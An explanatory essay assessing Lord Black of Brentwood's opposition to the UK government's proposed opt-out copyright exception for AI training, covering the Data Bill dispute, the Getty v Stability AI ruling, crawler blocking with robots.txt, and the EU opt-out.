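# Lord Black of Brentwood's case against a UK copyright exception for AI training

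## The opt-out proposal, its withdrawal and Lord Black's part in the debate

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a change to copyright law that would have let companies copy published works, including newspaper articles, to train commercial AI models without permission, unless the owner of a work had objected in advance. Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative member of the House of Lords and a long-serving executive of the company behind The Daily Telegraph, opposed the plan from the start. He argued that it would legalise theft, that publishers could not make an opt-out work in practice, and that an independent press might not survive it. In March 2026 ministers gave up the plan as their preferred policy. They have not replaced it or ruled out a different exception.

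### The existing law and the four options

Training a large AI model takes billions of examples, many of them copyright works, which the developer has to copy before training the model on them. Copyright owners control that copying, so anyone else needs their permission, usually a paid licence, unless a specific exception applies.

The UK has a narrow copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of text or other material, including the collection of data to train AI. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. For example, a university linguist can copy ten years of a newspaper to which the library subscribes and count how often a word appears, but a company building a chatbot to sell cannot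 use the exception.

Whether this left the law unclear was disputed. In a Lords debate of 30 January 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025), the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones accused the government of wrongly assuming that the law was uncertain, since commercial developers plainly had to license their training data. Lord Foster of Bath, who had secured the debate, noted, however, that some developers claimed a separate exception, for temporary copies, already covered training. A bigger gap is that the 1988 Act governs copying in the UK, while developers often train their models in countries with looser rules.

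The government's consultation, "Copyright and Artificial Intelligence", ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It offered four options, which ministers later restated in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

- Option 0: do nothing, so that copyright and related laws stay as they are.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright, requiring licensing in all cases.
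- Option 2: a broad data mining exception.
- Option 3: a data mining exception with an opt-out and transparency measures.

Ministers preferred Option 3, an opt-out or "rights reservation" system under which developers may copy a work unless its owner has forbidden it in a machine-readable form. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, told peers on 30 January that the government wanted to give owners control over their material so that they could protect it and earn money from it, give developers access to high-quality material, and make it clear which works developers had used. He also promised that ministers would not go ahead unless the system was simple, effective and usable by owners of all sizes.

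Suppose the Telegraph publishes an investigation that anyone can read free online. Under existing law, a company that wants to copy it in the UK for a commercial training set needs the newspaper's permission, and may not copy it if the newspaper never replies. Under Option 3, the company could copy it without asking or paying, provided it had lawful access to the page and the newspaper had not opted out by reserving its rights. If the newspaper had opted out, the company would still need a licence. The newspaper would keep its copyright either way, but it would have to opt out to prevent copying, instead of the company having to ask permission.

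Lord Vallance, the minister, did not accept that this took anything away from owners. He argued that despite their legal rights, owners often could not control how others used their work or get paid for it, and that new artists and those working alone were in the weakest position. He said a usable opt-out, supported by transparency, would give owners more control than they had.

### Lord Black's career and interests

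According to Wikipedia's *Guy Black, Baron Black of Brentwood*, Lord Black ran the political section of the Conservative Research Department from 1986. He was executive director of the Telegraph Media Group from 2005 to 2018 and then became its deputy chairman. He has also chaired the News Media Association, the newspaper publishers' trade body, according to InPublishing's *Lord Black of Brentwood becomes NMA chairman*.

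Lord Black had campaigned for press freedom long before the debate over AI. In a July 2025 speech, included in Parallel Parliament's *UK Streaming and Cinema Sector* (2026), he recalled three decades of this work, including eleven years seeking the repeal of section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. That section threatened to make newspapers that did not belong to an approved regulator pay their opponents' legal costs.

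Lord Black declared his Telegraph post in each of the 2025 speeches described below. His interest was direct, because the Telegraph's articles were among the material developers would have been free to copy. That is a reason to be careful with his forecasts about the future of the press, but it matters less for his claims about law or technology, which anyone can check.

Lord Black made the same declaration on 2 March 2026. Four days later, the German media group Axel Springer agreed to buy the Telegraph's owner, according to Fortune's *Axel Springer strikes $766 million deal to buy the Telegraph* (2026). GXpress' *Pedal-to-the-metal with Springer’s Telegraph plans* (2026) reported that by early July the purchase had gone through and the newspaper had a new chief executive and a new chief financial officer. It is unclear whether Lord Black is still deputy chairman under the new owner. Lord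 Clement-Jones had named Axel Springer among the publishers that already had a deal with OpenAI.

### The Data Bill

Lord Black spoke on AI and copyright on 28 and 30 January, 12 and 15 May, and 7 and 22 July 2025, and on 2 March 2026. Most of these speeches were part of a dispute over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government had not meant to be about copyright. The bill was already before the Lords when the consultation opened. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer (one who sits with no party), used it to propose amendments that would make AI developers disclose what they copy and obey UK copyright law.

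On 28 January Lord Black spoke directly after Baroness Kidron and called the government's preferred exception "fundamentally flawed and wholly impractical", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. He also criticised the Conservative leadership for not formally backing the amendments, calling this "incredibly short-sighted" in a party with a long commitment to a free press. Peers passed the lead amendment by 145 votes to 126. The division list, UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), shows 22 Conservatives in favour, including Lord Black, and none against. Labour peers cast 122 of the 126 opposing votes.

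Viscount Camrose set out the front bench's worries in the debate two days later. He argued that owners can enforce copyright only if they know that someone has infringed it, and that with a large model it is very hard to establish whether the developer used a given work, or in which country. He thought an unenforceable law might be worse than useless because it would create false confidence. He saw more hope in international technical standards, such as digital watermarks that identify copyright material. Both Conservatives objected to unlicensed copying but differed over whether a UK statute could stop it, so their disagreement was narrower than Lord Black's language suggested.

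In the same debate Lord Black complained that the opt-out proposal was untested, that no working version existed anywhere, and that ministers had published no impact assessment. Lord Vallance, the minister, disputed the last point. The government had published a 22-page assessment of the options, which the independent Regulatory Policy Committee had rated green. But he conceded that it contained no detailed economic data, because little was publicly available.

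The Commons removed the amendments. When the bill returned to the Lords on 12 May, Lord Black supported Baroness Kidron's new version in a speech about property, creativity and democracy, and the Lords passed it by a majority of nearly 150. Two days later the government had the Commons reject it on grounds of financial privilege, the rule that gives the elected House the last word on measures that cost public money. On 15 May Lord Black asked ministers a question nominally about the value of UK creative content on the world market for AI training, and used it to accuse them of "manipulating parliamentary procedure". Baroness Twycross, the culture minister in the Lords, replied that financial privilege was a principle, not just a procedural tool, and that the Data Bill was the wrong place for copyright rules. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament (2025).

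By then the split among the Conservatives had largely closed. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, another Conservative, attacked the government in the same session in much the same terms as Lord Black. Conservative MPs voted for a further version of the amendment in the Commons on 3 June, as Baroness Kidron told the Lords the next day in a speech published by Westminster Brief. The government still overturned the amendment in 38 minutes.

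Ministers made some concessions on reporting. They had already promised a study of how AI developers use copyright works, and in the Commons debate of 3 June, published by Westminster Brief (2025), they widened it to cover models trained overseas and the question of who should enforce the rules. The Lords considered the Commons amendments on 11 June, and the bill became law that month. Sections 135 and 136 of the Act require the government to publish an economic impact assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, but neither duty changed what a developer may copy. PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* gives the deadline as 19 March 2026.

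On 7 July, in a question on AI and the news media reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2025), Lord Black reminded Baroness Twycross that ministers had promised immediate action when the Act was passed, and asked when some of it would come. The answer was that officials were still working through the consultation responses. On 22 July, in a debate about who may own newspapers, he said that the Act had made the industry's position worse, a point he admitted making "with perhaps monotonous repetition".

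### The withdrawal

The government received 11,520 responses to the consultation, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. About 3% of the responses counted favoured the opt-out proposal. This is a poor measure of national opinion because people chose whether to respond, most of those who did spoke for copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated or adapted campaigners' template letters. It does show that ministers had failed to persuade the people the opt-out was supposed to help. Not everyone who rejected the proposal agreed with Lord Black. Some respondents from AI and research disliked it because it would have been stricter than other countries' rules and so would not have drawn AI development to Britain.

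On 2 March 2026, with the report almost due, Lord Black asked about Netflix's abandoned bid for Warner Bros. Discovery and whether ministers would rule out "any new copyright exemptions" that let big technology companies scrape UK content. According to the transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Twycross declined to say before the report came out. The Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, had heard that the government was considering an exception for commercial research, and warned that all the early training of AI models is technically research and development.

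The government published the report on 18 March, a day before the deadline. It said that a broad exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward, citing the strength of feeling in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence and the speed at which AI and foreign law were changing. The Secretary of State went slightly further in a written statement the same day, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), saying that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

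This was a victory for the opponents, but it fell short of what Lord Black had asked for two weeks earlier. The government said it would gather more evidence and consider other approaches, and it did not rule out a new exception. The newspaper industry had anticipated that dropping the opt-out might leave room for other exceptions. In the News Media Association's *NMA Welcomes Lords Select Committee Report On AI And Copyright* (2026), published on 6 March, chief executive Owen Meredith treated the opt-out as already abandoned and backed a Lords committee's call for ministers to rule out any exception, including one for commercial research. It is unclear whether Lord Black has commented publicly on the March report.

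In place of a policy the statement contained a programme of work:

- a consultation in the summer on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a person's voice or face;
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn;
- a review of how creators can control their work online, covering technical standards and input transparency (disclosure by developers of which works they used and how they got them);
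- a working group on whether government should help independent and smaller creative organisations to license their work.

The last two had no dates.

### The position in late 2026

A change of prime minister then split up responsibility for the policy. Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, and his administration disbanded the science and technology department, which had issued the March statement (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister of Cabinet rank, but the announcement did not mention intellectual property, according to World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. Official letters also differed on where Narayan was based. A Commons committee wrote to him on 4 September at both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department (House of Commons, 2026,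 *AI safety and ARIA governance*), while a letter he sent on 23 September named only the Cabinet Office in its heading (Narayan, 2026).

On 27 August the business and science department replied to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a public petition for a legal duty of disclosure. The department was still working on the review of creator control and had not decided whether to support such a duty.

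Newspapers have meanwhile taken up a more limited measure, a private member's bill from the Conservative MP Damian Hinds, drawn up with the News Media Association. It would make bots that visit UK websites declare who operates them and how the content will be used. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* that on 16 October the heads of eight national newspapers, including the Telegraph's editor, Chris Evans, asked Burnham to back the bill. It would make it easier for publishers to see who is copying their content, without changing the scope of copyright.

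Three days before that, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, had written to Ian Murray, the creative industries minister, at a third department. She opened the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), by asking which minister and department now lead on AI and copyright. She requested answers by 30 October, and it is not clear whether Murray has sent any. She also went through the March promises. The summer consultation on digital replicas had not begun, and the review of creator control, which bears most directly on newspapers, still had no publication date. She asked whether the labelling taskforce existed yet and whether its autumn report was still on course.

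## Whether an opt-out would legalise taking journalism without consent

Lord Black's charge of legalised theft rests on an argument about property. He never set it out step by step, but his speeches supply most of the parts:

1. An article belongs to the people who made it. Lord Black said this on 12 May 2025, when he told peers that creators had owned their work and lived off it since the copyright Act of 1709. "It is their property and the law protects them," he said, in the transcript in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.
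2. Anyone who copies an article commercially needs the owner's consent. He took this for granted on 30 January, in a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, when he spoke of "years of copyright theft" by AI firms and asked ministers to enforce the law they already had.
3. An owner who says nothing has not consented. This premise is a reconstruction. Lord Black did not put it in these words, but the argument does not work without it.
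4. So a rule that treats silence as permission makes it legal to take journalism without paying. Here he came close to the full claim. Lord Black of Brentwood's *Protecting content creators* (2025), a page on his own website, says the opt-out "would in effect allow AI firms free access to material".

Ministers accepted the second premise as a statement of current law. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a technology minister, confirmed it to the Lords in November 2024. The Earl of Devon, an intellectual property lawyer, quoted her words to the government on 28 January, according to Hansard.

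But copyright law has exceptions, and newspapers rely on them every day. A critic, for example, can quote a novel in a review without asking the novelist. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer who had signed the Kidron amendments, told the House that AI had raised the question of whether Parliament should treat training as "fair dealing", the legal name for permitted uses of this kind. Owning the articles doesn't settle that question, so Lord Black needs a further reason why copying a whole archive to build a product is unlike quoting a paragraph. He argued mainly on economic grounds, saying that the copying destroys the business that pays for the articles.

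The third premise has better support than Lord Black gave it. On 15 May Lord Foster of Bath quoted the US Copyright Office, which had just found that an opt-out "is inconsistent with the basic principle that consent is required". Baroness Twycross, the culture minister, told him she was listening but did not agree, in the exchange published by Parallel Parliament. In evidence to MPs, the News Media Association also cited an opinion by the barrister Nicholas Caddick KC that the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids an opt-out. The treaty bars governments from making authors complete a formality before they can enjoy or exercise their rights, and Caddick counted having to reserve those rights as a formality. But the EU already has an opt-out, and its member states belong to the same convention.

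Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered the charge of theft on 30 January, saying that the aim was "quite the opposite of theft: it is to give more control", according to Parallel Parliament. He had made the same point two days earlier, adding that the exception would cover only material lawfully made available, so it would not excuse the use of pirated copies. He also said that copyright would still apply to whatever a model produced.

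This reply concerns practical control, while Lord Black's argument concerns entitlement, and both could be right. A publisher with a strong right that it cannot enforce might do better with a weaker right and good tools. But the tools Lord Vallance described were disclosure and technical standards, and neither depends on an exception. Lord Freyberg, a crossbench peer, asked Lord Vallance to confirm that transparency would not be conditional on the opt-out. Lord Vallance agreed that transparency was important but did not give that assurance. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative whose committee had studied the subject, pointed out that the amendments' transparency measures would work whether owners had to opt in or opt out. The government could therefore have offered publishers more control and kept the requirement for permission, and the exception itself was for the benefit of developers.

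### The homeowner's open door

On 12 May Lord Black asked peers to imagine that the government wanted someone who had bought a house and filled it with possessions to leave the front door wide open. Anonymous passers-by could take whatever they liked and sell it, and the owner would have no legal protection. "It is legalising theft," he said.

Lord Black's comparison, which began "Unless this Bill is amended", was about a Data Bill without input transparency, not about the opt-out. As Baroness Jones had told the House earlier in that debate, published by Westminster Brief, the bill did not change copyright law, and it contained neither an opt-out nor a power to create one, so it did not literally legalise anything. Lord Black's complaint was that a law nobody can enforce is no protection. He wanted owners to know "when theft is taking place" and have some form of redress. He called this a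 lock, although it seems better suited to detecting theft than preventing it.

Three days later he asked whether the government's position was that, if enforcing the law cost money, "we must just let criminals get away with theft". This is again a complaint about enforcement, and it assumes that the taking is still illegal. His January speeches criticised the exception itself. On 28 January he attacked a "sweeping text and data-mining exception" that would weaken British copyright, and on 30 January he called the opt-out model "deeply flawed". Quoting "legalising theft" as his verdict on the opt-out misapplies a phrase he used about enforcement.

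The phrase fits the opt-out in one respect, because an exception would have made some copying lawful that the law now forbids. But the comparison is a weak description of the owner's loss. A burgled homeowner no longer has the television, whereas a newspaper whose article a developer has copied still has the article and can sell it to readers or license it to somebody else. For the same reason, copying without permission is not theft in English criminal law, which requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently. The newspaper may lose a licence fee, or readers who get the same information from a chatbot. Those losses can be serious, but somebody has to show how large they are.

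The other problem is that an opt-out is itself a kind of lock. A closer comparison would be a law allowing strangers to walk in and photograph the contents of any house that did not display an approved notice. Most people would probably still object to it. They would be objecting to having to put up the notice, and wondering whether the strangers would obey it, which is a different grievance from having no protection at all. (The Sun, in an editorial that February, compared the opt-out to leaving a handwritten note asking a gang of jewel thieves to spare the gold.)

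### The Make It Fair campaign

The newspapers made a similar charge publicly on 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, in a campaign called Make It Fair. The News Media Association organised it and the Society of Editors backed it, according to Nation.Cymru. Almost all national dailies and many regional ones wrapped their print editions in the same cover and gave their home pages to the same message. The Financial Times and the Racing Post appear to have been among the few that kept their own front pages (Maher, 2025, *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition to AI*). Weekly papers were to follow over the next week. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album on the same day in a parallel protest.

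According to the cover, the government wanted to change the law to favour big technology platforms so that they could "use British creative content to power their AI models without our permission or payment". That wording comes from the campaign's press release, ALPSP's *Make it fair*. A QR code linked to a page where readers could write to their MP.

The cover did not mention that owners could opt out, so its claim was true of some works and false of others. The Sun and The Times, in their editorials, and Mail Online, in its coverage, did discuss the opt-out and explained why they thought it inadequate. Lord Black had also been more exact than the cover in January, when he named the opt-out, gave reasons for thinking it would fail, and welcomed the government's "apparent aim to provide transparency and facilitate licensing". Neither Maher's report nor the association's account of the campaign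 mentions him, although he had chaired the association and the Telegraph contributed an editorial and an article by Baroness Kidron.

Most of the evidence about the campaign's effect comes from its organiser. The News Media Association's *Make It Fair* says that 11.2 million people saw the campaign on the first day and that more than a third of those who saw it took some action, such as sharing it online or contacting an MP. That would mean more than 3.7 million people acted within a day, which is hard to believe without a count of the letters, and the association does not give one. It also cites a OnePoll survey in which 69% of Britons, and 82% of those who had seen the campaign, supported its aim, described as preventing changes that would let AI firms use creative works "without permission or payment". That description also left out the opt-out. The higher support among those who had seen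 the campaign may show that it persuaded them, or only that newspaper readers were already more sympathetic. YouGov polling quoted in the association's evidence to MPs found that 72% thought AI companies should have to pay for training content, which suggests that much of the public agreed anyway.

The campaign's effect in Parliament is even harder to isolate. Two days after the front pages, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether creators would get restitution for the "grand theft" already committed. Baroness Jones offered none, and told another peer that it was premature to legislate on transparency before officials had analysed the responses, according to Hansard (2025). The association and two other copyright bodies held a reception for the campaign in Parliament on 13 May, according to the British Copyright Council's *BCC Make it Fair Campaign Rally of Parliament*. The Commons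 rejected Baroness Kidron's amendment the next day. When ministers dropped the opt-out in 2026, they cited the strength of feeling in the consultation, but the campaign was only one expression of that feeling.

### What the Kidron amendments would have required

Lord Black's alternative was to leave copyright law as it was and make developers disclose what they copied. The amendments that peers passed in January 2025 went further than that. Baroness Kidron explained them in the debate and again in written evidence to MPs. According to Kidron, in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, they would have:

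- made operators of crawlers and general-purpose AI models obey UK copyright law if they marketed their products in the UK, wherever the training took place;
- made them reveal who ran each crawler and why, and which individual works they had copied;
- given the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, power to fine them, and let copyright owners sue.

Operators would also have had to use separate crawlers for search indexing, for training, and for fetching current pages to answer a user's question. HSF Kramer's *Data (Use and Access) Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025) describes how a publisher could then have blocked the AI crawlers without becoming harder to find in a search engine. The News Media Association suggested that disclosure could work like a request for one's personal data, where the copyright owner would ask the company first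 and go to the regulator only if it refused.

The version of 12 May was narrower. The amendment, printed in the House of Lords' *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Reason*, required ministers to make transparency regulations within 12 months. Companies offering AI models to a significant number of UK users would have had to publish information about their data, give owners a way to identify each of their works in it, and name their bots. Ministers could have set lighter rules for small firms. But the amendment dropped the duty to obey UK copyright law when training abroad, and Baroness Kidron told peers that it "would not change copyright". After the Commons rejected it, she asked for less in each new version. By the end of May her text required only a ministerial statement and a draft bill, both within three months of the government's promised report on AI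 and copyright.

Lord Black argued on 12 May that disclosure would be enough, because developers who had to declare whose content they were taking would know that they would "end up in the courts if they do not negotiate a licence". At present the Telegraph might suspect that a developer had trained a model on its archive but be unable to prove it. With a searchable record, it could find its articles, threaten to sue, and expect an offer. He regarded this as enforcing existing law, although in January he had praised the first set of amendments for "expanding UK copyright law to cover any AI model linked to the UK".

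Lord Tarassenko, who has founded two AI companies, thought the May text was unworkable. He said the UK has no register of copyright works, so a developer spending one second on each of a billion items would need more than 31 years to check who owned them. Lord Freyberg answered that LAION, a public dataset used in AI, already documents more than five billion images, and that companies search it on behalf of owners. Lord Tarassenko's calculation also assumes that the developer makes the checks, and makes them one at a time. If the developer only has to list what it copied, owners can look for their own work. Baroness Jones made the more modest objection that much online material lacks the labels needed to match it to an owner. She also warned that disclosure would not be a "silver bullet" for small creators who still had to go to court.

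Baroness Twycross's defence on 15 May was mostly about procedure. She said that the amendments were well intentioned but ignored work that had to come first, and that ministers would not legislate until they had "a practical plan". On financial privilege, she reminded peers that the country had fought a civil war over taxes and the primacy of the Commons. Financial privilege is a reason for the Lords to give way on a measure that costs money, but it has no bearing on whether developers were taking journalism unlawfully. Waiting for a plan also allowed the copying to continue.

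### Training abroad and the Getty case

Disclosure leads to licences only if the publisher has a legal claim, and AI companies dispute that. In the debate on the Data Bill, their legal position is described mostly by opponents and ministers. The News Media Association reported that developers deny having to follow UK copyright law when they train outside the UK. Baroness Kidron's evidence reports two industry arguments, neither of which shows that training is lawful. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology firms, warned that disclosure could expose trade secrets, and a briefing by techUK, another industry body, pointed to the use of AI in detecting disease and forecasting floods.

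Ministers often said that the law was uncertain and cited the pending court cases. The News Media Association replied that the law is not unclear just because a defendant fights a case. It added that an opt-out would not cure the uncertainty, because developers could still dispute whether they needed a licence for works whose owners had opted out. The second point is a good one, but an exception would still have settled the law for all other works, which are probably most of what is online.

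The first major UK judgment came on 4 November 2025. Getty Images, a photograph agency, had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on its pictures. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The High Court therefore did not decide whether commercial training in the UK infringes copyright. The judge later had wording added to the court's order to make this clear, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

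Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies made by somebody else, such as pirated DVDs. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it would have infringed copyright had the work been done in the UK. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) sets out this reasoning. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as software, can count as an "article" for this purpose, as *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) notes. But she held that a model which does not store or reproduce the pictures is not an infringing copy of them.

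Suppose a developer copies the Telegraph's archive onto servers in Virginia, trains a chatbot there and sells it in London. Under this ruling, the newspaper has no UK claim over the training, and none over the import of the model unless the model contains copies of its articles. It could sue in the United States, where the outcome would depend on the doctrine of fair use. The opt-out would not have changed this, because it would have legalised copying only within the UK.

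The ruling also weakens Lord Black's case for the May amendment. Under that amendment, a developer that had trained its model in Virginia would have had to tell the Telegraph which articles it used, but the newspaper could not have won a case in a British court over the training alone. The January amendments would have closed this gap by applying UK copyright law to models trained abroad, which would have considerably extended the law rather than only enforcing it. Baroness Kidron had told MPs that British creators believed the law already covered such models once they reached the UK, and gave Getty's claim as her example.

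That question is still open. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending, and it is unclear whether the Court of Appeal has heard it. If Getty wins, a publisher could have a claim in Britain over a model trained overseas, and a record of the model's training data would be much more useful.

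## Whether news publishers could use an opt-out in practice

Lord Black's practical objection to the opt-out does not depend on his moral one. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, he told peers on 30 January 2025 that the opt-out was hard to judge because nobody had tested it and "a working rights reservation regime does not exist anywhere else on the planet". He had "severe doubts" that anyone could build one. Even if someone did, he said, the administrative work would impose an unsustainable cost on even the largest news publishers, while local papers and freelancers writing on Substack "simply would not stand a chance".

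Even a small paper can declare an opt-out fairly easily, but getting every developer to find and obey it is much harder.

### How a publisher refuses a crawler

In its March 2026 report the UK government described the main tools that website owners use against crawlers, the programs that visit web pages automatically and copy their contents. A newspaper might work through them in this order:

1. It puts a text file called robots.txt at the root of its web address, where a crawler can read it before fetching any pages. The file sets out which parts of the site a crawler may visit.
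2. In that file it names the crawlers it wants to keep out. To refuse the one OpenAI uses to collect training data, for example, it writes the crawler's name, GPTBot, and underneath it an instruction not to visit any page. It does the same for every other unwanted crawler, and updates the list when new ones appear. Most large AI companies publish the names of theirs.
3. It blocks crawlers at the server. A robots.txt file is only a request, so a publisher that wants to enforce it has to stop sending the pages. Network companies will do this on its behalf. Cloudflare launched a service in July 2025 that blocks AI crawlers by default, and lets the owner admit them for some purposes and not for others.
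4. It labels the work itself. A photograph or text file can carry hidden data, known as metadata, that names the owner and forbids training. The label is supposed to go wherever the file goes.

Several popular website platforms let site owners complete the first two steps by ticking a box. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is also working on a version of robots.txt that would let a site refuse a whole category of crawling, such as crawling for training, without naming individual crawlers. By March 2026, its working group had not agreed how to treat crawlers that fetch a page to answer a user's question, the use that depends most on fresh news.

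Google and Meta both backed robots.txt in their responses to the consultation. Google said site owners overwhelmingly told it that they understood the file and could use it to get what they wanted. That may well be true for search engines, which are what site owners have mostly used it for. The publishers object to what happens after they have written the file.

### Where refusal fails

A rule against a named crawler doesn't stop one that hides its name. The News Media Association told the government that some AI developers' bots impersonate reputable bots or human readers, switch between internet addresses and get past the puzzles meant to keep machines out. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, reported that some scrapers pass themselves off as a Google bot, which works because a newspaper can hardly risk blocking Google. She also cited the network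 company Fastly, which found that bots make up 49% of web traffic and that 99% of that bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable. Fastly sells protection against bots, and "unverifiable" must include many harmless ones, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how much of the traffic is illicit AI scraping.

People also repost articles and pictures elsewhere. In the January debate Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher, described a museum visitor who photographs a painting by an artist who has opted out, then posts the picture on a social network that permits AI training on its users' uploads. The artist's opt-out has no effect on that copy. Labels attached to the file were meant to solve this, but the Association of Photographers told the government that anyone can edit them and that platforms frequently remove them on upload.

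An opt-out comes too late for material that developers have already collected. Editing a newspaper's robots.txt file today does not affect a copy of its archive made in 2022. A central register of opt-outs could help, since a developer could check it and drop the listed works from a dataset before training the next model. The European Commission has ordered a feasibility study of such a register. The register would need more infrastructure than a text file, and developers would have to agree to consult it.

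An opt-out can fail publishers even when the crawler follows robots.txt. When Lord Black spoke, Google was building its AI search summaries from pages collected by its ordinary search crawler. A newspaper could use a separate robots.txt entry to stop Google from training its Gemini models on the paper's articles, but the articles could still appear in the summaries. To keep them out through robots.txt, the newspaper had to block the search crawler, which also removed it from Google's search results.

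Newspapers have most of these problems already, under a law that requires permission. A developer willing to break that law would ignore a reservation as well. The exception would have made the difference in cases where a refusal fails and nobody has behaved dishonestly. Suppose the Telegraph licenses an article to a news aggregator whose own site has reserved nothing. Today a developer that copies the article in the UK from the aggregator for commercial training needs the newspaper's permission all the same. Under Option 3 it could have replied that it had lawful access to the page and found no reservation there. Whether that defence succeeded would have depended on drafting that the government never produced. (A copy that a reader had pasted into a forum ought to be different, because Lord Vallance, the science minister, had said the exception would cover only material lawfully made available.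 A crawler has no easy way to tell the two apart.)

### A small local paper

A weekly paper in a market town might have an editor, two reporters and a website on a popular platform. The editor can opt out of every AI crawler on the platform's list in about a minute by ticking one setting, which so far makes Lord Black's prediction look wrong.

That week the paper reveals that the council plans to close the swimming pool. A crawler that is not on the list copies the story the same afternoon. A regional site that shares articles with the paper republishes it without an opt-out. The paper posts its photograph of the pool on social media, and the platform strips out the label forbidding training. Ten years of earlier stories may already be in datasets. The editor will not block Google because many readers come from search.

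To find out whether a developer had ignored its opt-out, a small newspaper would have to read its server logs, identify crawlers that hide their identity, and establish that a particular model was trained on its story. Nobody there has the time or the training. A national newspaper has staff who can do the first two tasks, and it can pay for better blocking. But it cannot do the third either, because UK law does not require developers to disclose what they used. Lord Black was right that small publishers would be worse off. He attributed this to the burden of opting out, but most of the burden lies in checking whether developers comply.

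His claim about the largest publishers is harder to support. He gave no figure for the "unsustainable cost", and news sites were already writing increasingly detailed robots.txt files without an exception. Creative businesses told the consultation that they feared significant costs from applying a standard across many platforms and monitoring compliance, but those costs fall most heavily on people with no technical staff. The Startup Coalition, which represents smaller AI developers, said they had a similar worry about the expense of reading and obeying everyone's reservations.

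One option would be to make developers responsible for filtering out work whose owners have opted out. The BPI, the record companies' trade body, pointed out that online platforms already use software to recognise and filter out copyright recordings, and that the developer of one audio model used such tools to clean its training data. Text is harder to filter because newspapers often quote and rewrite each other, but a developer could at least search for exact copies of opted-out articles.

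### The 40% figure

Lord Black's one statistic was that more than 40% of the top 100 English-language news websites "do not block ...", even though, he said, these publishers had the knowledge and resources to do so. He gave no source or date, so it is impossible to tell which crawlers the count included or whether it covered only robots.txt files, which would have missed any site that blocks crawlers at the server.

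He took the figure as a sign that blocking is difficult, but it is weak evidence for that. When a large publisher has the resources to block crawlers and does not, the most likely explanation is often that it chose not to. It may have sold a licence to an AI company and want that company's crawler to visit, hope that chatbots will send it readers, or think a voluntary file is not worth the trouble. By the same count, under 60% of the sites were blocking at least one AI crawler.

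Blocking has become more common on the web generally. The UK government cites Cloudflare's 2025 review, which found that robots.txt files fully blocked AI crawlers more often than any other kind. The review covered all types of website, so it can't be used to update Lord Black's figure for news.

The figure does support a different argument that he did not make. Under Option 3, a site that blocked nothing and had not reserved its rights in some other way would have permitted AI training on its content, whatever its reasons. If even a quarter of those sites had not got round to opting out, some of the best-resourced newsrooms in the English-speaking world would have permitted training on their archives by oversight. A local paper would be even more likely to make that mistake.

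### The European opt-out

The European Union has had an opt-out in law since 2019. Article 4 of that year's copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, including commercial mining, unless the owner has reserved the right. For works published online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Option 3 was close to this, as Lord Vallance said two weeks after the debate in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He added that many AI companies and copyright owners already knew the European system, and accepted that there was more to do.

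Lord Black was mistaken if he meant that no country had such a regime, but he said "working", and that claim is much stronger because courts were still deciding what counts as a valid reservation. Lord Holmes of Richmond, another Conservative, raised a German case in the same debate. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, the organisation behind the public image dataset, for downloading one of his pictures from an agency whose terms of use prohibited automated copying. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 because it was carrying out scientific research, for which EU law provides no opt-out. The judges suggested in passing that terms written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. The appeal court also found for LAION in December 2025, and held that the agency's terms were not a machine-readable reservation given the technology available in 2021, when the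 download took place.

A Dutch ruling of October 2024 is more awkward for newspapers. Several publishers had used robots.txt to refuse particular AI crawlers by name, and an Amsterdam court held that this did not reserve their rights against HowardsHome, a media-monitoring company they had not named. On that reasoning, a publisher that follows the usual advice and names the crawlers it knows about may have reserved its rights only against those. It could instead forbid every crawler except a few it trusts, but it would risk shutting out useful ones it has never heard of.

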